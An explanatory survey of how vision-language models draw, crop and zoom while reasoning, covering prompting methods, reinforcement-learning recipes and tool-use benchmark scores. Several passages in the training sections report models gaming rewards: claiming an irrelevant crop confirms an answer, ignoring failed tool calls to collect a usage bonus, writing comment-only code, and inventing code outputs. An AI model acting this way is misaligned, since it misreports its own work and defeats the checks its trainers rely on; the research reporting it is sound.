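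The largest gains, on graphs, are the hardest to interpret because networkx can both draw graphs and compute the largest flow or compare two graphs. A model with access to it could improve through either the pictures or the computation. Hu and colleagues gave the open model LLaVA-NeXT, which had no tools, the last picture that GPT-4o had drawn for each problem. The 34-billion-parameter version improved from 0.8% to 14.1% on network flow, from 81.6% to 87.1% on convexity, and by about two points or less on geometry and chess. The 13-billion-parameter version improved from 11.1% to 22.2% on geometry and from 5.8% to 36.7% on chess. The pictures alone therefore helped, but on network flow they brought far less than the 41 and 64 points in the table. Either LLaVA's weaker visual perception or the missing code could explain the difference.

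Some scores with Sketchpad also changed considerably between versions of Hu and colleagues' paper, while the scores without it stayed the same. In the first version, GPT-4 Turbo scored 93.1% on even and odd functions with Sketchpad, a gain over its score without it, but the revised table shows a loss. GPT-4o's score on chess fell from 81.2% to 64.6% in the revision, and GPT-4 Turbo's score on network flow rose from 63.3% to 96.8%. GPT-4o gains on every task in both versions, but the size of the gain on any one mathematical task is uncertain.

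On photographs, the models chose tools that suited the task. They mostly used detection, the sliding window and cropping for V\*Bench, and the depth map for depth questions. Depth maps raised GPT-4o's score by 12.1 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by only 2.4, which Hu and colleagues take to mean that GPT-4o was better at reading them. A separate network trained to estimate depth produces these maps, so unlike an auxiliary line, they give the model information it didn't have.

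Hu and colleagues also ran earlier methods with the same GPT-4 models. On V\*Bench, VisProg upgraded with GPT-4o scored 32.4%, about half of GPT-4o's 66.0% alone, probably because errors accumulate across its modules. Set-of-mark images lowered GPT-4o's score to 49.0%, but adding the original photograph raised it to 68.1%. On spatial relations, however, marks alone gave 83.2%, slightly more than Sketchpad's 81.1%.

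To find out where Sketchpad fails, Hu and colleagues compared its plans with those of people. On the geometry problems, people drew the same auxiliary line as GPT-4o 80% of the time. Two people who read GPT-4o's full plans for ten problems from each visual task judged 92.8% of them valid. The plans were usually sound, and most errors came later, when a detector missed an object or the model misread a simple feature of the picture. Math problems took only 2,200 to 3,200 tokens each, but a V\*Bench question took about 26,600, which cost 13 cents at the time.

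### Whiteboard-of-Thought: drawing what the question describes

*Whiteboard-of-Thought* (Menon, Zemel and Vondrick, 2024) starts from a question posed in words, without an image. The question describes a circle with a vertical line that meets its right side and runs downward, and asks which lowercase letter this makes. The answer is "q", but GPT-4o, reasoning in text about bowls and stems, answered "b".

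Whiteboard-of-Thought prompts the model to write drawing code, with either Matplotlib or Turtle (a simple Python package that moves a pen around the screen), and not to answer until it has seen the result. For the letter, the code draws a circle of radius 50, moves the pen to the circle's right edge, and draws a line 100 units down. A program runs the code and sends the picture to GPT-4o, which identifies the letter as "q". The prompt contains no examples and the system uses no specialist vision models, so it isolates the effect of drawing better than Sketchpad does.

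Menon and colleagues tested Whiteboard-of-Thought on two kinds of text problem, ASCII art and navigation. ASCII art consists of pictures made of typed characters, which a language model receives as a string of symbols rather than a shape. In the navigation problems, the model follows written directions around a map of a given shape. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent when it answers at once, reasons in words first, or draws.

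| Problem | At once | Reasoning in words | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII digits | 19.6 | 21.6 | 66.0 |
| ASCII words | 24.8 | 27.2 | 66.4 |
| ASCII kanji | 1.1 | 1.1 | 73.8 |
| Navigation, circle | 14 | 25 | 41 |
| Navigation, hexagon | 3 | 8 | 61 |
| Navigation, triangle | 16 | 26 | 55 |
| Navigation, square grid | 68 | 98 | 50 |
| Navigation, rhombus grid | 63 | 51 | 52 |

Drawing halved accuracy on the square grid. Positions on a square grid are easy to write as pairs of numbers, and GPT-4o tracked them almost perfectly in words. The other shapes have no such simple notation, and drawing a map improved accuracy on them. The ASCII words, which come in five styles, show the same pattern. In the "Bubble" style, the string contains the word itself with some extra characters around it, so GPT-4o read every word correctly as text but only 42.1% after drawing. In the "3D" style, the letters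 exist only as shapes, and GPT-4o scored 0% in words and 92.1% with a drawing. A third style, made of dots, remained hard, at 11.8% even with a drawing.

Since a fixed program can turn ASCII art into an image, Menon and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o needs to write its own drawing code. With the fixed program's images, it scored 22.0% on the word task, below the score for text alone. It tended to read the small characters instead of the large letters they formed, or guessed phrases common in programming such as "hello world". GPT-4o's own drawing code did better because it could adapt the picture to the style of the text.

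The digits came from real images of handwriting, so testing GPT-4o on the originals helped locate the source of the remaining errors. It recognised only 80.8% of them, so even perfect drawings would not have raised its accuracy much beyond that. Menon and colleagues sorted the errors by hand into code that crashed, drawings that a person would also find unreadable, and good drawings that GPT-4o misread, which were the largest group. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' results on photographs, where the plan was usually sound and the model's visual perception was the weak point.

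### Training models to draw

Prompting relies on whatever drawing skill a model already has. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to draw, which requires training examples. *V-Thinker* (2025) generates some of these with prompts that ask a model for a new problem, Python code that loads the figure and draws auxiliary lines on it, and a worked solution that relies on those lines. *DeepSketcher* (2025) pairs a solver model with a separate drawing tool. Its prompt instructs the solver to request a drawing whenever it is less than 99% confident, and to wait for the result before answering.

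*MentalThink* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw in SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes with positions and sizes. SVG is common on web pages, so language models' training data contains a lot of it. For a question about a room, the model might sketch a floor plan with the table and the door, add an arrow for the direction someone faces, and then use the sketch to decide what is on that person's left. A program renders each sketch and adds the picture to the conversation, for up to five turns. Invalid SVG ends the attempt.

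The first stage of training used about 200,000 examples. A quarter taught the model to describe pictures as SVG, another quarter showed reasoning with SVG sketches, and the rest were general spatial questions. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a quarter of the reward for SVG that renders and three quarters for a correct answer. The practice questions came from the training portions of VSIBench, which tests the sizes, distances and directions of things in a scene, and MindCube, which tests mental rotation and changes of viewpoint. The table compares the result with the untrained model, with ViLaSR-7B (an earlier model trained to draw on images between reasoning steps), and with GPT-5 from August 2025.

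| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ViLaSR-7B | MentalThink | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSIBench | 31.0 | 44.6 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| MindCube (short version) | 36.0 | 35.1 | 76.0 | 56.3 |
| ViewSpatial | 36.8 | 35.7 | 62.5 | 45.5 |
| SpatialViz | 26.8 | 31.3 | 38.7 | 7.2 |
| OmniSpatial | 39.2 | 19.2 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| MMSI | 27.8 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 41.8 |

ViLaSR beat the untrained model on three of the six tests and did worse on the other three, so training a model to draw does not always help with spatial questions. MentalThink improved on every test, though by only 0.2 points on MMSI, and two of its three largest gains were on the tests its training questions came from.

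It is less clear how much of this comes from drawing. On VSIBench, the SVG examples alone raised the score from 31.0 to 44.4, the general spatial questions, which contain no sketches, added another 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning added 1.2. The trained model drew a sketch for 18.5% of questions that mainly need perception and 63.7% of those that need several steps of reasoning. It evidently also used what it learned in training when it did not draw.

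In their one direct comparison, Lin and colleagues used the same teacher model to supply examples of reasoning in plain text, boxes with coordinates, or SVG. SVG scored 39.4 on VSIBench, against 24.5 for text and 17.4 for boxes, and 57.8 on MindCube, against 42.5 and 41.1. However, text was a weak baseline on VSIBench, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores higher than 24.5 without this training. Lin and colleagues did not test the finished model with its sketches switched off, which would have shown whether the sketches themselves help.

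### How a wrong drawing misleads

The model treats a returned image as evidence, even though the model itself may have decided what the image contains, so it can mistake an error in the drawing for a fact about the problem. Suppose that in the triangle example the model writes the endpoints of the new line as (−5, 3.5) and (5, 4.5). The line still goes through A and looks nearly horizontal, but it tilts by 5.7 degrees. If the model still treats the line as parallel to the base, it will wrongly read the angle at B as 47.4 degrees and the angle at C as 44.4. Checking that the angles add up to 180 degrees won't reveal the mistake, because the three angles at A still lie along a straight line.

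Hu and colleagues argue that a model which sees its drawing can at least notice such errors and change its approach, as it did with the balloons. This works for visible failures, such as a missing box. A box around the wrong object is harder to notice. So is a door on the wrong wall of a floor plan, because the model has only the plan to check against.

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, measured how often drawings help and how often they mislead, with models much newer than GPT-4o. They collected 1,200 problems in 12 categories, from geometry and chemistry to photographs of robots at work. To make sure the problems depended on seeing, they had one model describe each image in detail and another try to answer five times from the description alone. If it succeeded three times or more, they dropped the problem. They then ran each model in four settings:

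- Words only: the model reasons in text about the original image.
- Planned drawing: the model also specifies what it would draw and where, but no drawing takes place.
- Real drawing: a separate renderer carries out the request and returns the edited image.
- Corrupted drawing: the renderer returns a plausible image that is wrong in a way that matters for the question.

The drawing tools here are simpler than Sketchpad's. The model can highlight objects, add lines, crop and annotate, but it has no depth estimator or object detector to supply new information, and it doesn't write the drawing code itself.

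| Model | Words only | Planned drawing | Real drawing | Corrupted drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Real drawing beat words only for one model, o3, by 0.3 points. For the other three it was worse, by 5.6 points in the case of GPT-5.5. The average hides larger movements in both directions. With real drawings, o3 rose from 63% to 75% on questions about intuitive physics, while GPT-5.5 fell from 81% to 46% on geometry. More than half of that fall, 21 points, came merely from having to plan drawings, before the model saw any. (Each category has 100 problems, so differences of a few points within one mean little.)

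These results look very different from Sketchpad's, where GPT-4o gained on every task. Likely reasons are that newer models answer many questions well without help and have less to gain, that the specialist tools were missing, and the quality of the drawings. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick the most important drawing step in each attempt and score it from 0 to 1 on three points. All four models scored 0.96 or higher on whether they had asked for something relevant, 0.59 to 0.63 on whether the returned image showed what they had asked for, and 0.69 to 0.87 on whether later reasoning used the image. Two people who checked 240 of these attempts found the image accuracy scores fully reasonable 70% of the time and at least partly reasonable 93% of the time, so the scores are rough but usable.

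As with GPT-4o in 2024, the models mostly knew what to draw, but the images they got back were often wrong and did harm. Yan and colleagues compared planning a drawing with actually producing it on the same problems, and counted the answers that the image corrected and those it spoiled. When the image completely failed to show what the model had requested, spoiled answers outnumbered corrected ones by 6.1 percentage points on flat diagrams and 9.3 points on 3D scenes, while corrected answers led by 2.2 points on real-world images. When the image was fully accurate, the difference (corrected minus spoiled) was close to zero, at −1.2 points on diagrams, +0.3 on 3D scenes and +0.9 on real-world images. Accurate drawings mostly avoided harm but brought little benefit beyond what planning them had already achieved.

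Corrupting the drawings tests whether the models use them at all, and on the 3D scenes they clearly do. With corrupted images, o3's accuracy on questions that combine several spatial relations dropped from 59% to 35%, and Qwen3-VL's dropped from 49% to 33%. Across all four models, the loss on 3D scenes was largest, at 15.5 points, in attempts that GPT-5.4 had rated as making full use of the image. The pattern did not hold on geometry, where GPT-5.5 scored higher with corrupted drawings (55%) than with real ones (46%).

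Across the whole benchmark, corrupting the drawing changed the answer on 33% to 54% of problems, depending on the model, but accuracy fell by less than five points. Some of those changes would probably occur between any two runs of the same model. Still, a model's answers can depend on its drawings without the drawings making it more accurate.

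## How models are trained to crop and zoom during reasoning

Since the spring of 2025, many teams have trained models to crop and zoom by themselves instead of relying on a prompt.

Before that, systems that searched a large image followed a procedure fixed by their designers. Wu and Xie's V\*, for example, uses a separate search model, and ZoomEye (Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats the image as a tree, with the whole picture at the root and smaller regions as the branches. *InSight-doc* (2026) describes such early methods as scripted and usually limited to one round of search. Scripted methods can still work well. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists V\*Bench scores of 75.4% for V\* and 90.6% for ZoomEye. But someone has to design the procedure, and it may not suit other kinds of task.

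OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, needed no such script. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) explains that o3 could crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture as part of its own chain of thought, without help from specialist models. OpenAI reported a V\*Bench score of 95.7% and admitted that the model sometimes made redundant tool calls, but it did not publish the training method. (It has since retired o3 from ChatGPT.)

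Other teams then published their own training methods. *DeepEyes* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both appeared in May 2025, followed by *Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026). All four start from the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### One training run, step by step

Lai and colleagues trained Mini-o3 as follows:

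1. Collect examples. The team wrote six by hand, each with the thoughts, crops and returned images that lead to an answer. They had an existing vision-language model imitate these on new questions, and kept about 6,000 attempts that ended in a correct answer.
2. Fine-tune. Qwen2.5-VL-7B goes through the examples three times, and each pass makes it more likely to write similar thoughts and tool calls.
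3. Practise. The model makes 16 attempts at each new question. In every turn it either answers or crops, and it can crop the original image or an earlier crop. An attempt may last six turns.
4. Reward. Another language model compares the final answer with the reference answer. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
5. Update. An algorithm called GRPO adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat with new questions.

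Half of the practice questions came from DeepEyes's training data and half from VisualProbe, a set Lai and colleagues built with small targets, many distracting objects and large images. When they skipped steps 1 and 2, the model averaged one turn per correct attempt and scored 25.4% on the hardest VisualProbe questions, compared with 44.4% for the full training process.

### How GRPO works

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. From the 16 rewards it calculates an average and a standard deviation (a measure of how far they spread), and then gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

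advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of correct attempts more likely and that of wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If 15 attempts are correct, each correct one gets only about +0.3, because the model has little left to learn from the question. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B always or never answered correctly.

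GRPO also keeps each update small. In Mini-o3's version, there is no further benefit to making text from a good attempt more than 1.3 times as likely as before, or text from a bad attempt less than 0.8 times as likely.

The calculation covers only what the model wrote, including the coordinates of each crop, and skips the returned images. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a useless crop gets full credit whenever the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues show an example from their finished model, Thyme. When asked for the number on a train, it reads 2001 from the whole photograph, crops an irrelevant part, and then writes that the crop confirms the number. In training, this attempt would have earned the full reward for a correct answer.

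### Getting a model to use the tool

A model that has just learned to crop is still much better at reasoning in words. Its attempts with crops fail more often and receive less reward, and many training questions don't need a crop, so reinforcement learning teaches it to stop cropping. Su, Wang and colleagues call this the "learning trap". When they rewarded only correct answers, the share of attempts that used a visual operation (zooming, or picking frames from a video) fell from about 55% to zero within 240 updates.

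Their remedy is a bonus for using visual operations, which shrinks as the model uses them more. Suppose the target is 30% and only 2 of 16 attempts at a question zoom in, which is 12.5%. Each of those two attempts earns a bonus proportional to the 17.5-point shortfall, whether or not its answer is right. Once five attempts zoom in, the bonus is zero. A separate penalty applies to attempts with too many operations. With this reward, the use of visual operations dipped during the first 50 updates, stayed level for about 150, and then climbed to around 80%.

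A model can earn the bonus even when its tool calls fail. One version had seen no examples of recovering from a bad crop, and its tool calls increasingly failed. It ignored the error messages and answered from the first pass, which earned it both the bonus and the reward for a correct answer.

DeepEyes closes part of this loophole by paying a bonus only when the answer is correct and the model has made at least one crop. Zheng and colleagues compared three versions:

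| Bonus for cropping | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| For any attempt with a crop | 87.4% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Only if the answer is also correct | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped cropping. Having some bonus mattered far more on HR-Bench than making it depend on a correct answer.

DeepEyes also skips the example trajectories, so the first crops depend on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's existing ability to locate objects. To make early success more likely, Zheng and colleagues kept questions about small details only if a crop of the correct region made them answerable. For the first 20 updates, the model cropped more and more but chose regions poorly. From then until about update 45, it cropped often and chose regions better. After that, it made fewer crops without losing accuracy.

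A reward can also discourage tool use by accident. In *S1-VL*, ScienceOne AI (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for scientific images and wanted it to avoid needless tool calls. The first version of the reward gave full marks for efficiency to attempts with at most one tool call, and the model stopped calling the tool. The revised version gives 0.5 for a correct answer, 0.3 for consistent reasoning, 0.1 for efficiency and 0.1 for any use of the tool. An attempt with no tool call now gets nothing for efficiency.

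The consistency part includes a check that the other recipes lack, in which a judge model decides whether the last crop contains enough information to answer the question. But an attempt without a tool call can earn at most 0.8, while one with a single crop can earn 1.0, so the model still earns more by cropping, even on a question it could answer directly.

### Longer searches and free-form code

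DeepEyes makes only about one crop per question on HR-Bench 4K, which is too few when the target could be anywhere in a crowded scene. Lai and colleagues found two obstacles to longer searches. The first is that images use too much of the model's 32,000-token context. At the default limit of 12 million pixels, a single image can take about 15,300 tokens. With that limit, the trained model averaged one turn per question and scored 36.1% on the hardest VisualProbe questions. Lowering the limit to 2 million pixels, or about 2,550 tokens, raised these figures to 6.5 turns and 48.0%.

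The second obstacle is the six-turn limit in training. At the start of training, more than 20% of attempts reached the limit without an answer. Such attempts normally earn 0, like wrong answers, so the model learns to answer early. Lai and colleagues set the advantage of unfinished attempts to zero, so that the update neither encourages nor discourages them. This raised the score on the hardest questions from 32.2% to 44.4% and the average length of correct attempts from 3.0 to 5.5 turns. Although the model never took more than six turns in training, its accuracy at test time kept rising as the limit was raised from 4 turns to 32.

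Thyme instead widens the range of operations by having the model write Python code, which can crop, rotate, increase contrast or do arithmetic. A program runs the code in a sealed environment. Code makes the learning trap worse, because one wrong character can make a whole attempt fail, and the model then learns to avoid code. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues made the program repair small faults, such as bad indentation or a crop that extends past the edge of the image. They also used different temperatures for reasoning and code. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. During training, Thyme writes its reasoning at temperature 1, which gives varied attempts, and its code at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token.

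Thyme also tested three additional rewards, each given only for correct answers. Rewarding just the answer and its format gave an average of 63.6 over seven benchmark scores. Adding a reward for code that runs raised the average to 64.5 but led the model to write pointless code, including blocks of only comments. A reward for the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another model, lowered the average to 62.9. Rewarding answers that followed from the reasoning gave the best average, 65.7, and Thyme uses this reward.

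Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, to use image tools before releasing it. Comparing a model built on Qwen3-VL with its starting model therefore shows the effect of further training on a model that already had tool training.

### What the gains are measured against

Each of the four teams compared its finished system with the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering without tools, rather than with the trained model when its tool was switched off. The table gives V\*Bench scores in percent, and the gains that Fu, You and colleagues (2026) found in *LogT* when they ran three of the systems and the baseline under the same conditions.

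| System | Qwen2.5-VL-7B without tools | Trained system with its tool | Reported gain | Gain in the shared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 71.2 | 90.1 | 18.9 | 3.7 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 70.4 | 84.3 | 13.9 | 2.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 75.5 | 88.2 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Thyme | 76.4 | 82.2 | 5.8 | – |

The same untrained model scores from 70.4% to 76.4% in the teams' own tests, and 79.6% in the test by Fu and colleagues, who asked it to reason step by step. DeepEyes's largest gain is therefore partly due to a low baseline. DeepEyes also scored lower when other teams tested it, with 83.3% in both Fu and colleagues' test and Lai and colleagues' test.

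The shared test has its own biases. Fu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own system. They also stopped Pixel Reasoner from enlarging the boxes it crops and had every model always choose the most likely token, which Lai and colleagues had found makes long searches repetitive.

The choice of baseline matters because the trained systems have a tool and have also practised on thousands of questions about small details, which could improve their answers without any crop. To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data with reasoning in words only. It scored 88.5% on V\*Bench, so the tool added 1.6 points, or three questions, of the 18.9-point gain. The tool made a larger difference on HR-Bench 8K, where details are smaller, with scores of 72.6% with the tool and 60.8% without it.

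Similarly, the version of Pixel Reasoner that had stopped using its tool still scored 81.1% on V\*Bench, 10.7 points above the untrained model. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that DeepEyes, retrained with the released code, scored 85.5% on V\*Bench with the tool and 83.3% without it.

Gains on other tests were smaller, and a few scores fell. Thyme rose from 68.8% to 77.0% on HR-Bench 4K but dropped from 88.4 to 86.3 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. S1-VL scored 92.7% on V\*Bench, against 86.9% for its baseline, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. ScienceOne AI lists Qwen3-VL with the ordinary models rather than with those that manipulate images, although Alibaba had already trained it to do so.

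### Faults in the training examples

Most training methods begin with examples written by other models, and the trained model can copy their mistakes. Su, Wang and colleagues first had GPT-4o solve questions with the tool. In some attempts, GPT-4o made a bad tool call, ignored the result and still gave the right answer. Training on these attempts would teach a model that returned images don't matter. The team switched to a fixed template in which GPT-4o describes the whole picture, the team inserts a zoom to the region known to contain the answer, and GPT-4o describes that region before answering.

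Pixel Reasoner and Thyme also train on examples with a deliberately wrong crop followed by a correction, so that the model learns to recover. When Zhang and colleagues trained Thyme on every round of these examples, it tended to make a poor first crop and then fix it, so they trained only on the last round. An early version of Thyme was also trained to predict the outputs of its code, and it began to invent outputs instead of waiting for the program. It scored 72.7% on V\*Bench, below the 76.4% the model scored before this training. When it was no longer trained to predict the outputs, its score rose to 78.5%.

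ScienceOne AI collected the published examples of Thyme and V-Thinker, added its own, and checked them all for such faults. Some examples cropped the same area repeatedly. Others returned blank or badly blurred images, or made crops that did not match the reasoning around them. Six filters remove examples that fail any of these tests:

1. The code has the right format and a program can parse it.
2. The reasoning supports the answer, so the answer is not right by luck.
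3. The returned images are not blank or a single colour.
4. Each returned image matches what the reasoning set out to find.
5. The last image contains the evidence needed to answer.
6. Later steps do not repeat earlier ones on the same region.

Some examples pass all six filters even though the question is easy to answer without the crop. ScienceOne AI deletes the image steps from these, keeps the written reasoning, and uses them as examples of answering directly. Before any reinforcement learning, leaving out the filters lowered the fine-tuned model's HR-Bench 4K score from 85.0% to 80.3%. Leaving out the conversion of needless crops lowered it only to 84.0%, but the score on a medical test fell from 58.4% to 51.4% and on a galaxy classification test from 42.5% to 34.7%. Without the conversion, the model had learned to crop where cropping didn't help, which interrupted reasoning that worked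 well in words.

The questions can also be too easy. According to Fu and colleagues, earlier teams usually had a model write questions from a whole image, which produced questions about objects that are easy to find. Their method, LogT, picks an object that covers no more than 1% of the image and shows the question-writing model an enlarged view of it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 24% of these questions correctly in all eight tries. For the remaining questions, one model plans which regions to enlarge and in what order, and another follows the plan to write the training example.

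Fine-tuning alone on 7,100 such examples gave 87.4% on V\*Bench in the shared test, higher than DeepEyes or Pixel Reasoner. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format then raised the score to 92.1%. A bonus for cropping may therefore be unnecessary when the examples are good.

LogT's crops were also better aimed. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as well aimed if at least one crop covered 80% or more of the target. Of LogT's V\*Bench answers that used the tool, 72.1% met this standard after fine-tuning and 94.2% after reinforcement learning. Apart from Mini-o3, most of the other trained models aimed worse than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no training with the tool and was only prompted to zoom.

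## Scores of deployed models with and without image tools

The headline gains of the trained Qwen models came from comparing two different models, but Anthropic has published scores for its commercial models in which the same model answers the same questions with and without image tools. The scores are in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the company's safety and capability tests before release.

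In the runs with tools, the model could run code in a container, a sealed computing environment that held the image or PDF file and standard software libraries. It also had a separate tool for cropping images. Anthropic used the highest effort setting with and without tools, so the model could still reason at length in words when it had no tools. Each score is an average over five runs.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap |
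|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading charts) | Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | +43.6 |
| | Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | +47.6 |
| | Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | +53.4 |
| BenchCAD (rebuilding machine parts, 0 to 1) | Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 | +0.406 |
| | Fable 5 | 0.376 | 0.675 | +0.299 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 | +0.455 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% | −0.3 |
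| | Fable 5 | 82.7% | 87.1% | +4.4 |
| | Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% | +2.1 |

The same tools doubled Fable 5.1's score on charts and did nothing for it on documents.

### Reading values off charts

Chartography comes from Surge AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI models. It has 100 tasks on specialist charts that other tests rarely include, such as Kaplan–Meier charts (the share of patients still alive over time), wind roses, contour maps and Bode plots (how a circuit responds at each frequency). Experts set a range of acceptable answers for each chart, because some charts can be read more exactly than others.

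Reading a value off a chart requires judging a position precisely, which is hard to do from visual tokens. Suppose a hypothetical Bode plot has a logarithmic frequency axis that runs from 1 to 1,000 hertz and is 900 pixels wide. Each factor of ten spans 300 pixels, so a peak 450 pixels from the left is at about 32 hertz. If the model places the peak one 28-pixel token too far right, it answers 39 hertz, which is 24% too high. A short program that finds the tick marks and the top of the curve in the pixel data might be off by two pixels, an error of about 1.5%.

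A program like that can print the frequency as a number without returning any image, so the model gets a better answer without looking at the chart again. A crop could also help by spreading the peak over more tokens. Anthropic supplied the container and the cropping tool together, so the 43.6-point gap covers both, along with any arithmetic the model did in code. The gap is therefore at best a loose upper limit on the value of looking at the image again.

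The three models' scores span 13 points without tools and only 3.2 with them. Tools cut each model's error rate by about three quarters, from 57.4% to 13.8% for Fable 5.1, from 63.4% to 15.8% for Fable 5 and from 70.4% to 17.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 gained the most points from tools mainly because it made the most mistakes without them.

Anthropic ran Chartography at several effort settings and found that having the model crop and analyse the image in code can be much cheaper than extended reasoning alone, the main alternative to using tools.

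Anthropic's chart of these results also includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only their scores without tools, which come from Surge AI. The fair comparison is with Claude's 42.6%, since neither of the other models had a container.

### Rebuilding a part and checking it

BenchCAD tests whether a model can reconstruct a machine part from pictures. The model receives views of the part from four camera positions and writes a program in CadQuery, a Python library for describing solid objects. The benchmark has 17,900 parts from 106 industrial families, about half of them based on published engineering standards. Anthropic used a random sample of 1,000 parts, which in its experience gives scores within 0.01 of those on the full set. It also corrected the four camera positions, which were mixed up in the original instructions.

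The score is the volume shared by the model's part and the real one, divided by the total volume the two cover together. If the real part is a cube 10 millimetres on each side and the model makes it 12 millimetres tall, the shared volume is 1,000 cubic millimetres, the total is 1,200, and the score is 0.83. If the model makes it 23 millimetres tall, the score is 0.43. Fable 5.1's averages are close to 0.83 with tools and 0.43 without, although an average like these can also come from a mixture of near-perfect parts and complete failures.

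In BenchCAD, the container lets the model run its program, render the resulting part from the same four angles, and compare the renders with the pictures it was given, which cropping alone cannot do. Anthropic links the improvement to this kind of visual checking, and found that scores rose substantially with more computation, especially when the model had tools. Unlike a model working from its own sketch, a model in BenchCAD always has the target available, so a hole in the wrong place appears as a difference between the render and the target.

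Some of the gain probably comes from running code rather than from viewing images. A model that can run its code can fix a program that crashes, which it can't do when it has to submit the first version. It could even use the container to calculate a numerical pixel-by-pixel difference between the rendered and original views.

The models also differ in how well they use the tools. Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 without them (0.376 vs. 0.366) but much lower with them (0.675 vs. 0.821). A model's score without tools is therefore a poor predictor of its score with a container, at least on a task that rewards repeated checking.

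### Documents, where tools made little difference

GDP.pdf, also from Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on real PDFs from ten professional fields, including finance, healthcare, law and engineering. A model might have to interpret a dosage table spanning several pages, find a clause buried in an exhibit, or reconcile figures from different quarterly reports. Each task has a list of conditions that a good answer meets, and the score is the average share of conditions met. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers instead of the Gemini model that Surge AI uses.

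Fable 5.1 scored 0.3 points lower with tools, a difference too small to be meaningful. Fable 5 gained 4.4 points and Opus 5 gained 2.1, so Fable 5.1 went from the best score without tools to the worst with them. In the runs without tools, Anthropic cut off any PDF that exceeded its 32-megabyte request limit, while in the runs with tools the file was in the container. If this difference had any effect, it should have favoured the runs with tools.

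A likely reason for the small gaps is that many PDFs store their text as characters, which a model can receive without reading pixels. Cropping a paragraph adds nothing if the model already has its text. The hard part is then finding the right passages and combining them correctly, and the models already met more than four fifths of the conditions unaided.

The form of the input can affect scores on another document test, OfficeQA Pro, which has 133 hard questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards, scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. The data company Databricks tested Fable 5 with the pages as images and got 57.9%. The two companies used different test programs, so the format may not explain the whole nine-point gap, but Anthropic reports that every model does substantially worse when it works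 from the raw PDFs.

### The next model needs the tools less

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), vision is one of the areas that improved. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, gives these Chartography scores without tools:

| Model | Chartography, no tools |
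|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% |

Fable 5.1 scores 44.8% here and 42.6% in the system card. That 2.2-point difference is nearly as large as the 2.4 points separating the top three, so their order means little.

The rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is far larger. On this test, Fable 5.2 does without tools much of what Fable 5.1 needed a container to do. Because scores can't exceed 100%, tools can add at most 26.6 points to Fable 5.2's score, compared with 43.6 for Fable 5.1. If tools still removed about three quarters of the mistakes, Fable 5.2 would score roughly 93% with them, a gap of about 20 points.

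Several things could have caused that. The new model may encode charts in finer detail, or it may reason better about the positions it sees. It may also have been trained on some of the questions, since Surge AI keeps the tasks and accepted answers in a public code repository. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations are right. But they do show that a tool gap measured on one model may not hold for a later one. The gap measured on Fable 5.1 in September was out of date for Anthropic's best public model by November.

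### What Google and OpenAI reported

Google introduced Agentic Vision with its Gemini 3 Flash model in January 2026. The model writes Python code to crop, rotate or annotate an image, or to calculate something from it. Google reported that turning on code execution improved results by 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. A model that scored 70% would rise to between 73.5% and 77% if that gain is relative, or to between 75% and 80% if it is in percentage points.

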